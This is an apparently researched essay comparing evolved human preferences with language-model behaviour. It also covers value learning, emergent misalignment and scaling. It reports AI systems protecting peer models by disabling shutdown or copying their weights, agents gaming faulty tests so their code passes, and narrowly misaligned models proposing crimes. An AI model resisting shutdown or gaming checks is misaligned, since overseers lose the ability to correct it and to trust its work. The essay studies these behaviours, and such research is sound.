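Helping a relative costs time, food and sometimes safety. In the 1960s the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when a disposition to help can spread despite the cost. *Hamilton's rule* says that it spreads if

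*r* × *B* > *C*

Here *C* is the number of offspring the helper loses, *B* is the number the recipient gains, and *r* is their relatedness, roughly the chance that they share a given gene by descent. *Costly defense traits in structured populations* (2015) gives *r* as 1/2 for sisters and 1/8 for cousins.

Suppose a woman shares food with her sister in a bad winter, and as a result she can expect one fewer child while her sister can expect three more. Under Hamilton's rule, the sister's gain is multiplied by their relatedness, 1/2, which gives 1.5. This is more than the one child lost, so the disposition to share spreads. For a cousin, whose relatedness is 1/8, the same gain gives only 0.375, and the cousin would have to gain more than eight children for sharing to spread. Biologists still argue about how generally the rule applies, and one critical paper drew a rebuttal from 137 researchers.

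Nobody calculates *r* before sharing a meal. As with parental love, people respond to cues, such as having grown up in the same house.

A language model has no genes or offspring for the rule to apply to. Two copies of a model have identical parameters, but helping a copy doesn't lead to more copies, because the developer decides how many to run. A model can, however, learn from text how people treat their families. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) compared what models judged to be right, what they predicted people would do, and what they chose themselves. The models appealed to nearly the same mix of values when choosing for themselves as when judging what was right, and the weight they gave to loyalty changed with the question they were asked. A model may therefore know that people favour their relatives without applying the same standard itself.

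The closest thing to kin care in models' behaviour is protecting other models. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, every model tested acted to protect another model without being given that goal, for example by disabling a shutdown process or copying the other model's parameters elsewhere. Human concern for loved ones is one possible cause. The researchers told Fortune that others could be a general aversion to harming other agents or "something resembling AI solidarity". Kin care should weaken as relatedness falls, so a good test would compare how far a model goes to protect a copy of itself, an older version and a competitor's model.

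Engineers can also build in kin care. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) gives simulated agents artificial genes and adds other agents' rewards to each agent's own, in proportion to their genetic similarity. If two agents share three quarters of their genes, a favour that takes 1 from the helper's own reward and adds 3 to the other agent's gives the helper a net gain of 0.75 × 3 − 1 = 1.25. *Why Are We Moral?* (2025) prompts some of its models to care only about their own bloodline. Neither method shows that human text alone would produce kin care.

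### Fairness and reciprocity

Repeated exchange can explain why people also help non-relatives. Suppose the giver of a favour loses *c* and the receiver gains *b*. Two neighbours do each other a favour every time they meet, and after each meeting they have a probability *w* of meeting again. If one fails to help, the other never helps again.

Two neighbours who help each other each gain the benefit *b* minus the cost *c* per meeting. If the chance of meeting again is *w*, each gains (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) in total, on average. A cheat gains *b* once and nothing afterwards, so helping gains more than cheating if *wb* > *c*. This is Hamilton's rule with the chance of meeting again in place of relatedness. With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, the chance of meeting again must be above one third.

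Cooperation can break down if both neighbours know which meeting will be the last. Neither has a selfish reason to help at that meeting, so threatening to stop helping is ineffective at the one before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier meeting. Reputation can support fairness between strangers. *Information Bargaining* (2025) describes an evolutionary model in which fair offers emerge once people can see which deals someone has accepted, because people make low offers to those known to accept them.

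Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games. In the standard version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players who cooperate get 3 points each and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The models were told they would play ten rounds. The table shows how often three of them cooperated in games of this kind.

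| Model | After the partner cooperated | After the partner defected | In the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | under 2.7% |

People typically cooperate 10–20% of the time in the last round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time until round nine and then always defected, like a player who valued cooperation only for its benefits. Claude Opus 4.6 behaved more like a player who valued cooperation for its own sake, but Affonso notes that it may not have been inclined to reason backwards from the end.

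Overall cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. These rates aren't strictly comparable, because the largest models played only against fixed strategies, while most of the smaller ones also played each other. But the difference in opponents can't explain GPT-5 Nano's score, since it hardly ever cooperated even when its partner had just cooperated.

All these models learned from human writing, so the writing alone doesn't determine how cooperative a model is. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, while across Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. Affonso attributes the differences mainly to later training, which is plausible, although the developers' pretraining data differ too.

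In the *dictator game*, one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the split. People give away about 28% on average. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that a small Llama model gave away 46.4% in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*. When they told it to be selfish, it still gave 22.1%, not far below the human average.

They then found a direction in the model's internal activity that separated generous from selfish instructions, much like Anthropic's emotion vectors. Pushing the activity along this direction also changed behaviour in other games. In the *trust game*, an investor sends money to a recipient, who receives more than was sent and may return some of it. The model normally invested 16.4% of its money, but it invested 43.2% when pushed towards generosity and 2.8% when pushed the other way. The same push hardly affected its answers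 to reasoning puzzles, so the push seems to act on something like a general concept of generosity.

People invest about half their money in the trust game, according to Affonso's figures. The Llama model therefore gave more than people do when it could get nothing back, and less than people do when it could get something back. A preference shaped by repeated exchange should produce the opposite pattern. Human ratings may partly explain this result. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), participants judged every split that favoured the divider as less appropriate when an AI made it than when a person did. Raters who share this view would push a model towards equal splits, though nobody has shown that this happened here.

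In the *ultimatum game*, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can refuse, which leaves both with nothing. Anthropic's models offered 40–50%, compared with an average of about 40% for people. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) asked models for the lowest acceptable offer when dividing $100. Most answered about $20, but Meta AI would accept $1. *Outraged AI* (2025) let a model give up as many as 9 of its own 10 points to wipe out the earnings of someone who had divided points unfairly. It concludes that models put emotion ahead of cost. But a model has no use for points, so giving them up isn't the sacrifice that a person makes by giving up money to punish someone.

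### Group loyalty

People readily favour their own group, even when an experimenter has just sorted them into groups by whether they prefer paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. A plausible explanation is that our ancestors depended on their group for food and protection, so they benefited from standing by its members and being wary of outsiders.

Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2023), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, had 56 models write sentences beginning "We are" or "They are", aiming for 2,000 from each model. Another model classified each sentence as positive, neutral or negative. In base models, the odds of a positive sentence were 93% higher after "We are", and the odds of a negative one were 115% higher after "They are". Human sentences from four collections of web text showed the same bias, with odds 68% and 69% higher respectively. Models tuned to follow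 instructions were generally less biased. When tuned and untuned models of the same size were compared, tuning reduced hostility to outsiders but had no clear effect on favouritism towards insiders.

The researchers also changed the training text, which gives much better evidence of where the bias comes from. When they trained small models further on posts by American Republicans and Democrats, the odds of a negative sentence after "They are" went from 82% higher to 550% higher. When they first removed every positive "we" sentence and every negative "they" sentence from the posts, one model's biases stayed at or below their original level.

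The bias therefore comes from text, but it may not amount to loyalty, which would require the model to treat some group as its own. "We" in these sentences could mean a charity, a football club or a plumbing firm. The model belongs to none of them, but it has learned how people write about groups.

If models favor an in-group, other AI systems are the obvious candidate. In *AI-AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) gave models two descriptions of the same product, one from a real advertisement and one written by an AI. GPT-4 chose the product with GPT-4's description 88% of the time, and Mixtral 8x22B chose it 95% of the time. Human judges, who didn't know which description was the AI's, chose it 28% of the time. The results for scientific abstracts are harder to interpret, because people also preferred GPT-4's abstracts, 60% of the time.

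The 2025 version of the study added film summaries and had five models judge each other's writing as well as their own. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the results to test whether models favoured their own work. On average they chose it 1.9 percentage points more often than their general preferences would predict, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The analysis would almost certainly have detected a difference of 5 points.

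The models therefore prefer AI writing but show no detectable preference for their own. They were not told who wrote each text, so their choices could reflect a preference for familiar, predictable prose rather than loyalty to other AIs. This preference can still harm people who write their own advertisements. To test for loyalty, researchers could label the same text as human-written in one trial and AI-written in another.

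### Conformity

Copying other people is often sensible. In Rayo and Robson's model, a neighbour's store of food carries information about the coming winter. Going along with the group also avoids trouble with its members.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied how cheating spreads among AI agents. The agents received programming problems with a faulty test that correct code would fail. The rules allowed them to report the fault or submit correct code anyway, but not to write code just to pass the test.

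Seven percent of agents working alone cheated. When a shared record showed that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the work, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who saw them (34%) still cheated.

Warnings from honest agents worked better. With one cheater in the team and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning reduced this to 12, and two reduced it to 2.

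Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256, where each could see the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On the next problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Claude Opus 5.5, tested outside the networks, never cheated. It reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat.

Vaid compares this with human conformity and points out that models learn from human text and human approval. But the experiments don't show that the behaviour comes from human data. All the agents ran on already trained models, and nobody varied the training data, whereas Hu and colleagues did so for group bias.

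Agents may also have cheated for reasons other than conformity. They may have read the acceptance as permission. When Vaid told agents working alone, with nobody to copy, that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. Agents may also have copied the cheat because the record gave them a method that worked. But all 84 agents copied a cheat presented as a teammate's, while 72 of 84 copied the same cheat presented as their own earlier attempt, so who did it may matter a little.

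Copying is also less useful to these agents than it was to our ancestors, who could learn from neighbours with different experience. Agents that run on the same model and read the same instructions tend to make the same mistakes, so agreement among 256 of them is much weaker evidence than agreement among 256 people.

### Pain and pleasure

Pain protects an animal's body from damage, but the animal has to weigh it against other needs, as an antelope at a waterhole weighs thirst against fear. Researchers treat such trade-offs as some evidence that an animal feels something, because pain and pleasure could provide a common scale for comparing needs.

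Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, turned this into a written game. The model picks 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points, and its goal is to get as many as possible. In one version, the prompt adds that picking 3 will cause momentary pain, rated from 1 to 10. In another, it adds that picking 2 will bring pleasure. They ran each version 50 times on nine models. When the prompt mentioned no pain or pleasure, every model picked 3 every time.

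Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Command R+ picked 3 when the pain was mild and mostly switched to a lower number once the pain passed some threshold. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 prioritized avoiding pain however mild it was. GPT-4o gave up a point for pleasure that was strong enough, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet always took the points.

These models traded points against a *description* of pain. When they picked 3, the text continued and nothing else happened to them. An animal in a comparable experiment receives a real shock, and has nerves and a brain that resemble ours. A model that has read many accounts of people avoiding severe pain could make the same choices without feeling anything. Keeling and colleagues accept this and say their experiment can't settle whether models feel. They conclude only that some models may have a detailed picture of how strongly pain and pleasure motivate people.

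Some of the results look more like reactions to words than to pain. When the prompt described the pain in words instead of numbers, Command R+ avoided most of the stronger pains but went back to picking 3 when the pain was "excruciating". Claude 3 Opus refused to play 78% of the time when the pain was "extremely intense", but only 8% of the time when it was "excruciating". An animal that weighed felt pain against food should not become more willing to accept the pain as it gets worse.

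### Risk and time

Suppose a forager has ten days' food and the next harvest is eight days away. Someone offers to toss a coin for five days' food. The forager should refuse, because winning would add to a surplus that may rot, while losing would mean starvation. A forager with only five days' food should accept, because refusing means certain starvation. McDermott, Fowler and Smirnov use a foraging model in *On the Evolutionary Origin of Prospect Theory Preferences* to explain why people avoid risk in some circumstances and seek it in others.

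*Loss aversion* is the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. Researchers measure it with a number, λ. Someone with a λ of 2 would risk losing £10 on a coin flip only if they could win at least £20. Chen, Lakshminarayanan and Santos (2006), in *How Basic Are Behavioral Biases?*, found loss aversion in capuchin monkeys that had learned to trade tokens, which suggests it could be older than our species.

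The evolutionary explanation for loss aversion is open to question. In *Evolutionary selection pressures give rise to risky preferences in value-based decision-making*, Wu and Pulcu (2026) had 1,000 random strategies compete in each of 10,000 simulated environments, and risk-seeking strategies tended to win. However, rewards were never scarce in their simulation, so it left out the threat of starvation that favors caution. The human evidence is also disputed. One analysis of 150 studies put the average λ, the weight people give losses relative to gains, at 1.96, but a later analysis of the same data, cited by Yechiam and Tarabeih, found only 1.07 for bets with equal gains and losses. In *Three Theories of Choice and Their Psychology of Losses*, Lejarraga and Hertwig (2021) also report growing evidence against loss aversion as a general rule.

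Most current models show little loss aversion. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, offered nine models a choice between a sure amount and a gamble, and estimated λ, the weight given to losses relative to gains, at between 0.88 and 1.59. Most models took the option with the higher average payoff. When the averages were equal, they tended to take the sure amount, so they still showed some caution. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found a λ of about 1 in Qwen3 models that reason at length.

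When Marks and Vollberg asked models how winning or losing would feel, nearly all rated gains as more intense than equal losses. Gemini 3 Flash put large gains at the top of the scale but large losses only about halfway to the bottom. People doing the same task rate the two about equally. A base model also rated gains as more intense, so later training can't be the only cause. Marks and Vollberg stress that the ratings aren't evidence that models feel anything.

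A model will still show loss aversion if it is given a description of the bias. Loss aversion was the bias that models copied in Yechiam and Tarabeih's study, and their choices followed the value of λ (the weight on losses relative to gains) in the research summary they were given. This suggests that models contain information about the bias that doesn't usually affect their choices.

Impatience has a simpler evolutionary explanation, which is that a delayed reward may never arrive. If a store of twenty berries has a 10% chance of being raided each day, it has a 0.9⁷, or about 48%, chance of surviving a week. Waiting a week for the twenty berries therefore yields about 9.6 on average, slightly less than taking ten berries now.

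An animal seldom knows the risk exactly. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* explains that averaging over the possible risks can give a different formula, in which a reward *R* after a delay *t* is worth

*R* / (1 + *kt*)

A larger *k* means more impatience. If *k* is 0.2 per day, twenty berries in a week are worth 8.3 berries today, so ten berries today are the better choice. If both rewards were thirty days further away, the twenty would be worth 2.4 and the ten 1.4, so the twenty would be better. The preference reverses because a store that has already lasted a month is probably safe. People change their minds in the same way when they plan to save next month's pay and then spend it.

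In *Evolutionary origins of temporal discounting*, Villmoare, Klein and colleagues (2024) think impatience may instead result from a limitation of natural selection. In their simulation, a population moved towards a later reward only if that reward was much larger and not too far off. Any uncertainty about the later reward made this extremely unlikely, even when waiting would have brought a much larger benefit.

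Researchers measure a model's patience by offering it many choices between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. In *Sparks of Rationality*, most models did not discount later rewards in an orderly way. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) describes a model that gave an impatient answer to a question about 20 cents. When asked why, the model said it had no use for money and had based its answer on "a model of common human decision-making". A model's account of its own reasoning can be wrong, but this one fits the other evidence on risk and time.

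The table sets each preference beside what it was probably for and what would still have to be shown.

| Preference | Selected function | Evidence in models | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kin care | Helps copies of one's genes in relatives | Models protect other models | Relatives; a test of whether help falls with similarity |
| Fairness and reciprocity | Keeps exchange going with people one will meet again | Strong in some models, almost absent in others | A use for the gains; a clear split between the effects of text and later training |
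| Group loyalty | Keeps allies and guards against rivals | "We" and "they" bias that follows the training text; a shared taste for AI writing | A group the model treats as its own |
| Conformity | Learns from others and avoids conflict with them | Cheating spreads among agents | Evidence that it comes from human data |
| Avoiding pain, seeking pleasure | Protects and maintains the body | Some models trade points against described pain or pleasure | A body; evidence of feeling |
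| Loss aversion | Avoids losses that could be fatal | Weak or absent in most models, but easily copied from a prompt | A point at which losses become fatal; agreement on how loss-averse people are |
| Impatience | Takes rewards before they disappear | No orderly pattern in most models | A cost of waiting; stable results across different tests |

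## What is kept when preferences become general concepts

A baby's cry gets its parents out of bed even if they have never thought about ethics. Many people also hold a much broader idea, that the welfare of any being matters whether or not it makes a sound. *Abstraction* here means the move from a cue that triggers a response to a concept that applies to new cases. A language model learns about crying babies from human writing, without hearing the cry, so the concept is most of what it can get.

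The concept covers many cases that the cue does not, including a baby too ill to cry, a stranger's child abroad, a lobster in a pan, and people who will be born in 300 years. Someone with only the response to the cue would not help any of them, but might run to a recording of a cry.

The general concept of welfare also motivates people less than a baby's cry does. Most people who agree that a distant child's welfare matters will sleep soundly while that child goes hungry. A cry interrupts whatever the parent was doing, so the baby comes first. Believing that welfare matters doesn't determine whether someone should feed the baby, finish a report or give money to a hospital. A cry also comes from one particular baby, with an adult close enough to help, and it eventually stops, whereas the work of looking after every being's welfare never ends.

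A learner also has to work out how far the concept extends. People care about much more than they can show through their actions, so an AI that learns from those actions must predict the rest from a limited sample. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx calls this the value generalization problem.

### Natural abstractions

In *Alignment By Default* (2020), the AI safety researcher John Wentworth argues that a network may form a usable concept of human values just by learning to predict the world. He first considers a simulation of every molecule in a group of people. It would predict everything they do, so it must contain their values somewhere, but nobody could say which molecules to look at. Trees would be just as hard to find in a molecular simulation of a forest. Yet many real networks, trained only to predict, have a single neuron or a direction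 in their internal activity that responds to trees.

Wentworth's explanation is that "tree" is a *natural abstraction*, a concept that summarises everything about an object that makes a difference far away. Someone standing across a field cannot detect the exact position of a molecule in the trunk, because the random motion of the air in between wipes out its effect. Knowing that the object is an oak helps to predict shade, acorns and what other oaks will look like. A system with limited memory therefore does well to keep the summary and discard the molecular detail. If so, people and networks should arrive at many of the same concepts. Neither seems to have a concept for "a head or a thumb, but no other part of the body".

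Wentworth gives a 70% chance that networks trained for prediction end up with a simple internal representation of human values. Human values seem unlikely to be a natural abstraction, since natural selection assembled them from whatever rules happened to help reproduction, but Wentworth replies that trees are also an evolved jumble and are still a natural abstraction. Wentworth later gave at least an 85% chance to the narrower claim that the *things* people care about are natural abstractions, and was less certain about the values themselves.

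There is good evidence that brains and networks share concepts for objects. Networks that learn to recognise pictures develop activity resembling that in the visual areas of primate brains, and researchers have found similar matches between language models and people using language. Evidence about values is newer. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) compared models' internal activity on 48 sentences about good deeds and 48 about bad ones. They used the difference to define a direction, and the positions of 464 other scenarios along it tracked people's moral ratings of those scenarios. When they asked three of the models directly to rate actions, the models' ratings correlated with human ratings at between 0.91 and 0.98.

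That is close to what Wentworth predicted. But it is weaker support for natural abstractions than the match with primate vision, because the models learned from people's descriptions of right and wrong. A system that had only watched people might have formed different concepts.

People know that a good deed, a good sentence and a good watch are good in different ways, but Cho and colleagues also found that language models lose some of this context. They described 17 actions, from very wrong to very virtuous, in four versions each, with increasing numbers of grammatical mistakes. People's ratings of morality and grammar were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05, while the correlation for Gemma 3 27B was 0.40. On a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen2.5 7B gave a grammar score of −3.77 to a grammatically correct sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop, and 9.29 to an equally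 correct one about spending retirement savings on clean water.

The commercial models didn't confuse morality with grammar, but some of them, including GPT-5.4 nano, valued objects less when a sentence also mentioned something immoral. Price and grammar hardly affected the moral ratings. Reversing the moral direction inside open models made their ratings of grammar and price more accurate. The models had learned moral goodness from people very well, but they also applied it to questions where people don't.

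### From a concept to a goal

An AI can use a concept of human values to predict, please or manipulate people, just as a con artist needs an excellent understanding of what the victim values. For the AI to pursue those values, some further step has to turn the concept into one of its objectives.

Wentworth thinks that training on human feedback might, by luck, lead a network to pursue what people value, if it already has a simple representation of those values and can score well by using it. But the network could score better by learning how people produce the ratings, including their weakness for flattery. The ratings would have to be good enough to indicate human values, yet too noisy for the network to learn the raters' habits, and Wentworth warns that there may be no level of quality that meets both conditions.

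Given a simple representation, Wentworth put the chance of success at 10–20%. Multiplying by the 70% chance of such a representation gives 7–14%, in line with the essay's overall figure of about 10%. These are one researcher's guesses. Wentworth was optimistic that AI systems would understand human values, but expected that understanding to become a goal only occasionally. Wentworth thought the most likely failure was a system that had learned to look as if it was doing what people wanted.

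### Values about things that may not exist

An AI that set out to satisfy human values would still have to decide what those values are about. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), Wentworth gives the example of someone who wants ghosts to be happy. This person wants the ghosts themselves to be happy, so a comforting story wouldn't satisfy that preference, but the AI can't help the ghosts because they don't exist.

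Wentworth treats the person as choosing the action *a* that gives the highest value of

E[*u*(*X*) | *a*, *M*]

Here *M* is the person's picture of the world and *X* is the set of things in it, such as friends, trees and ghosts. The function *u* gives the value of each possible arrangement of those things, and E is the average value over the arrangements, weighted by how likely each is under *M*. The person can only infer *X* from what they sense. For example, they infer from the light reaching their eyes that a friend has come into the room.

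An AI will have a different picture of the world from the person's, probably a better one, and some of the things in *X* may have no counterpart in it. If the AI plans with the person's picture, it will repeat the person's mistakes, but if it plans with its own, *u* may have nothing to apply to. The *pointers problem* is that of finding what in the real world, if anything, corresponds to the things a person values.

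Asking people what they prefer doesn't solve this problem. Suppose an AI shows someone pictures of several possible futures and asks for a ranking. One future includes a genocide in a remote country, but the person ranks it lower only if a picture shows a news broadcast of mass graves. The AI may conclude that people want genocides kept out of the news. Observing people's choices can also miss things they care about, such as the happiness of strangers whom those choices will never affect.

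Natural abstractions would help some preferences carry over to an AI. Wentworth points out that even an alien would notice trees, because studying one tree helps to predict the next. An AI's model of the world will very likely include trees, children and injuries, so a wish that children should not be injured carries over well. Preferences about ghosts don't carry over well, because there are no real ghosts for the AI to model.

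The harder cases lie in between. Many people want a murderer to suffer because the murderer *deserves* it, a wish that plausibly evolved from the punishment of cheats. Some philosophers argue that nobody deserves to suffer. An AI that came to agree with them could drop the wish, keep honouring it, or replace it with a goal that punishment used to serve, such as deterring other murderers. People who stop believing in ghosts face a similar choice. Some lose interest in the dead, and others start to look after dead people's graves and reputations. The original wish doesn't determine which of these responses would count as satisfying it.

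### Gaps in the ranking

The formula assumes that people's values assign a number to every outcome. In *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, Dearnaley instead describes evolved moral intuitions as an approximate *partial ordering*, which ranks some pairs of outcomes but leaves others unranked, not even as equally good. People have clear intuitions against an AI killing everyone and in favour of fairness. Their intuitions are much less clear on questions that people still debate, and people have almost no intuitions about the geography of Jupiter's moons.

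Many complete rankings are therefore compatible with human intuitions. Many more are not, including that of a machine whose only objective is paperclips. Some fit imperfectly, to a degree that one person would accept and another wouldn't.

The concept of any being's welfare has this kind of gap. Suppose each person's welfare is a number, with higher numbers for better lives. One complete ranking places outcomes with higher total welfare above those with lower totals, and another ranks them by average welfare instead.

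| Choice | Option A | Option B | Better by total | Better by average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to share a catch | 50 people at 6 | 50 people at 5 | A (300 to 250) | A |
| Whether to move camp | 50 people at 4 | 50 people at 7 | B (350 to 200) | B |
| What size of society to found | 50 people at 7 | 1,000 people at 2 | B (2,000 to 350) | A |

In the first two choices there are 50 people either way, so the total is always 50 times the average and both rankings must order the options the same way. More choices of this sort would not reveal which ranking a person held. The rankings give opposite orders on the third choice, which our ancestors hardly ever faced. Philosophers still argue about it, and some reject both rankings. An AI trained on the familiar choices could learn either ranking, and nothing in its training would show that it had gone beyond the cases people's intuitions settle.

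An AI could in principle recognise when people's preferences don't rank two options, and ask them. The usual methods make that harder, because a reward model gives every answer a single number, and numbers always produce a complete ranking. Where the raters have no view, something else has to determine the score, such as what the reward model learned in pretraining. Using a partial ordering would not remove the pointers problem, since it would still rank things in people's picture of the world.

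### When narrow training spreads

Experiments on bad conduct offer some evidence of how models extend a lesson to unfamiliar cases. In *emergent misalignment*, training on a narrow task causes misbehaviour on unrelated ones. In the best-known example, Betley and colleagues used 6,000 examples of code to train a model to write insecure code, and the model then expressed a wish to harm people. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance.

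The effect also occurs outside code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Each set of bad advice made the model misbehave more broadly. After learning to give wrong answers about cars, it was asked for quick ways to make money and suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice had slightly more effect than absurd advice.

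Wang and colleagues got a similar result with reinforcement learning, which is better evidence of what was in the model beforehand. Thousands of written examples might contain traces of a malicious author, but a reward is just a number and contains far too little information to describe one. The researchers suggest that training draws on a representation of bad conduct that the model already has.

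Nadaf tested this idea on one model, Qwen2.5-14B, before training it on any bad advice. The model read identical passages twice, once with an introduction calling the speaker reckless and once with one calling the speaker careful. The differences in its internal activity were similar across four unrelated subjects, with an overlap score of 0.51, where chance would give less than 0.001. Blocking this shared pattern while the model trained on bad advice cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding the pattern to the original model, without that training, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

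So this model had something like a general concept of a reckless speaker, which could drive its behaviour on many subjects. But blocking the pattern also stopped the model from learning the bad advice itself, so the pattern did more than extend the lesson to other subjects. Nadaf started from a model that had already been through post-training, which leaves open whether the concept came from pretraining.

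Several later results are evidence against the idea that bad training pushes models down a single scale from good to evil. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured how far 822 prompts lay from the training examples in the original model's internal activity. The further away a prompt was, the less evil the trained model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and training data. Models that had only been told to act evil did not consistently show this pattern. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found that the misbehaviour was broad but uneven, and could predict much of the unevenness from the model's activity before the bad training.

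Li and colleagues then compared the directions that separate good from bad answers in differently trained versions of the Olmo model. The similarity is 1 for identical directions and about 0 for unrelated ones. It was 0.77 between the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice, and −0.04 between those for bad medical advice and insecure code. Removing the medical model's own direction reduced its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code direction raised them to 15.3%. If the model represented good and evil on a single scale, both removals should have reduced its misaligned answers.

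These results are more compatible with Nadaf's than they first appear, because a model may have a general concept of recklessness that training on code and training on medical advice draw on to different degrees, along with different related concepts. The results also fit the earlier description of a model as a mixture of authors. Bad medical advice is evidence that its author is someone who gives bad advice, and that person's faults would show most clearly when someone asks for more advice.

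Misbehaviour also comes in different kinds. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight models on 13 datasets and measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, sycophancy and hostility to humans. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could have very different mixes of these behaviours. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that bad training weakens some internal features and strengthens others. Strengthening the weakened features could restore good behaviour. But many of them caused little bad behaviour when suppressed in an ordinary model, so a model can apparently lose its helpfulness without becoming malicious.

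The villains seem to come from human writing. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) identified features that cause misalignment in four models and searched a million web documents for text that activated those features. They found recurring stories about villains, domination and the wish to do harm. Training models on those documents did not reliably make the models misaligned, but training them on questions and answers that another model had written from the same material did.

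Vetter and colleagues attribute the difference to the question-and-answer form or to the way models phrase things. The form is a plausible cause because a cruel answer in the assistant's place is evidence about the assistant, whereas a story about a tyrant is only evidence about tyrants. Models would then learn the concept of a villain from human writing, and later training would determine whether the assistant is one. Emergent misalignment is therefore also limited as evidence about evolved preferences. It shows that models connect many kinds of bad conduct, but not that they dislike cruelty or cheating. Human writers also connect many kinds of bad conduct, and people's shared dislike of cruelty and cheating may be one reason.

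Good conduct may spread in the same way. Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless examples were enough to reverse the misalignment caused by insecure code. Reversal may be harder than this result suggests. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), misaligned models also seemed to recover almost at once, but mainly because the training answers differed in length. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could switch repeatedly between good and bad behaviour.

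Qureshi, introducing an interview with Betley's co-author Owain Evans, uses the term "emergent alignment" for the possibility that narrow training in good conduct makes a model behave better in general. Encouragingly, when Tice and colleagues added stories about well-behaved AIs to pretraining, the model also made better choices on topics the stories had not covered. But those topics still concerned how an AI assistant should act. If good conduct spreads as unevenly as bad conduct does, it will be weakest in the situations least like the training examples, where people's own intuitions also give the least guidance.

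## What changes with larger models and stronger optimisation

As AI systems grow more capable, people give them tasks that are less familiar, so good conduct that holds up only in familiar situations becomes a bigger problem. Researchers call this growth in capability *scaling*. The term covers several changes that can happen separately, and each could affect an inherited preference differently.

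| What grows | Example | What it could do to an inherited preference |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters and data | A new model is ten times as large and learns from more text | Make the model represent it more accurately and apply it more consistently |
| Optimisation against a reward | The same model trains ten times as long on its scores | Exaggerate whatever the reward measures and wear away the rest |
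| Power over the world | The same model runs a company's hiring instead of drafting its emails | Leave the preference as it was, but remove what kept it from doing much harm |

### Errors that appeared and vanished

Human reasoning errors were an early sign of what a model's size can change. In *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022) gave OpenAI's models 150 puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer. In one, a potato and a camera together cost $1.40, and the potato costs $1 more than the camera. Many people say that the camera costs 40 cents, but it costs 20 cents.

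| | Tempting wrong answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 babbage | under 5% | 15% |
| GPT-3 curie | 21% | 15% |
| GPT-3 davinci-003 | 80% | 5% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 15% | 59% |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 96% |
| People | 55% | 38% |

The smallest models avoided the human mistake only because they couldn't follow the question. Davinci-003 could follow it, and gave the tempting wrong answer more often than people did. ChatGPT did so less often, but size alone doesn't explain the improvement, since ChatGPT usually wrote out its working before it answered. When Hagendorff and colleagues told davinci-003 to use algebra, its share of tempting wrong answers fell from 80% to 29%. But GPT-4 still got 88% right when it had to answer without any working.

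These models are now old. Newer ones showed little loss aversion in the experiments on risk, but they can still pick up a bias from a description. Yechiam and Tarabeih designed one test of this with two imaginary currencies, Tenits and Tanas. The prompt describes them as worth exactly the same, but adds that people prefer 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. The model then chooses between a lottery that pays 10 of one or the other and a safe amount in one currency. Sometimes the safe amount is worth only half as much as the lottery, so a model that chooses it to satisfy the pointless preference gives up half the value.

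The camera puzzle has a right answer, so a better model can learn to stop making the mistake, but no such answer would remove a fear of death or a liking for one's own group. A larger model should also get better at predicting when people will make mistakes, so it could still write "40 cents" as a careless character's answer in a story.

### Whether larger models have more consistent preferences

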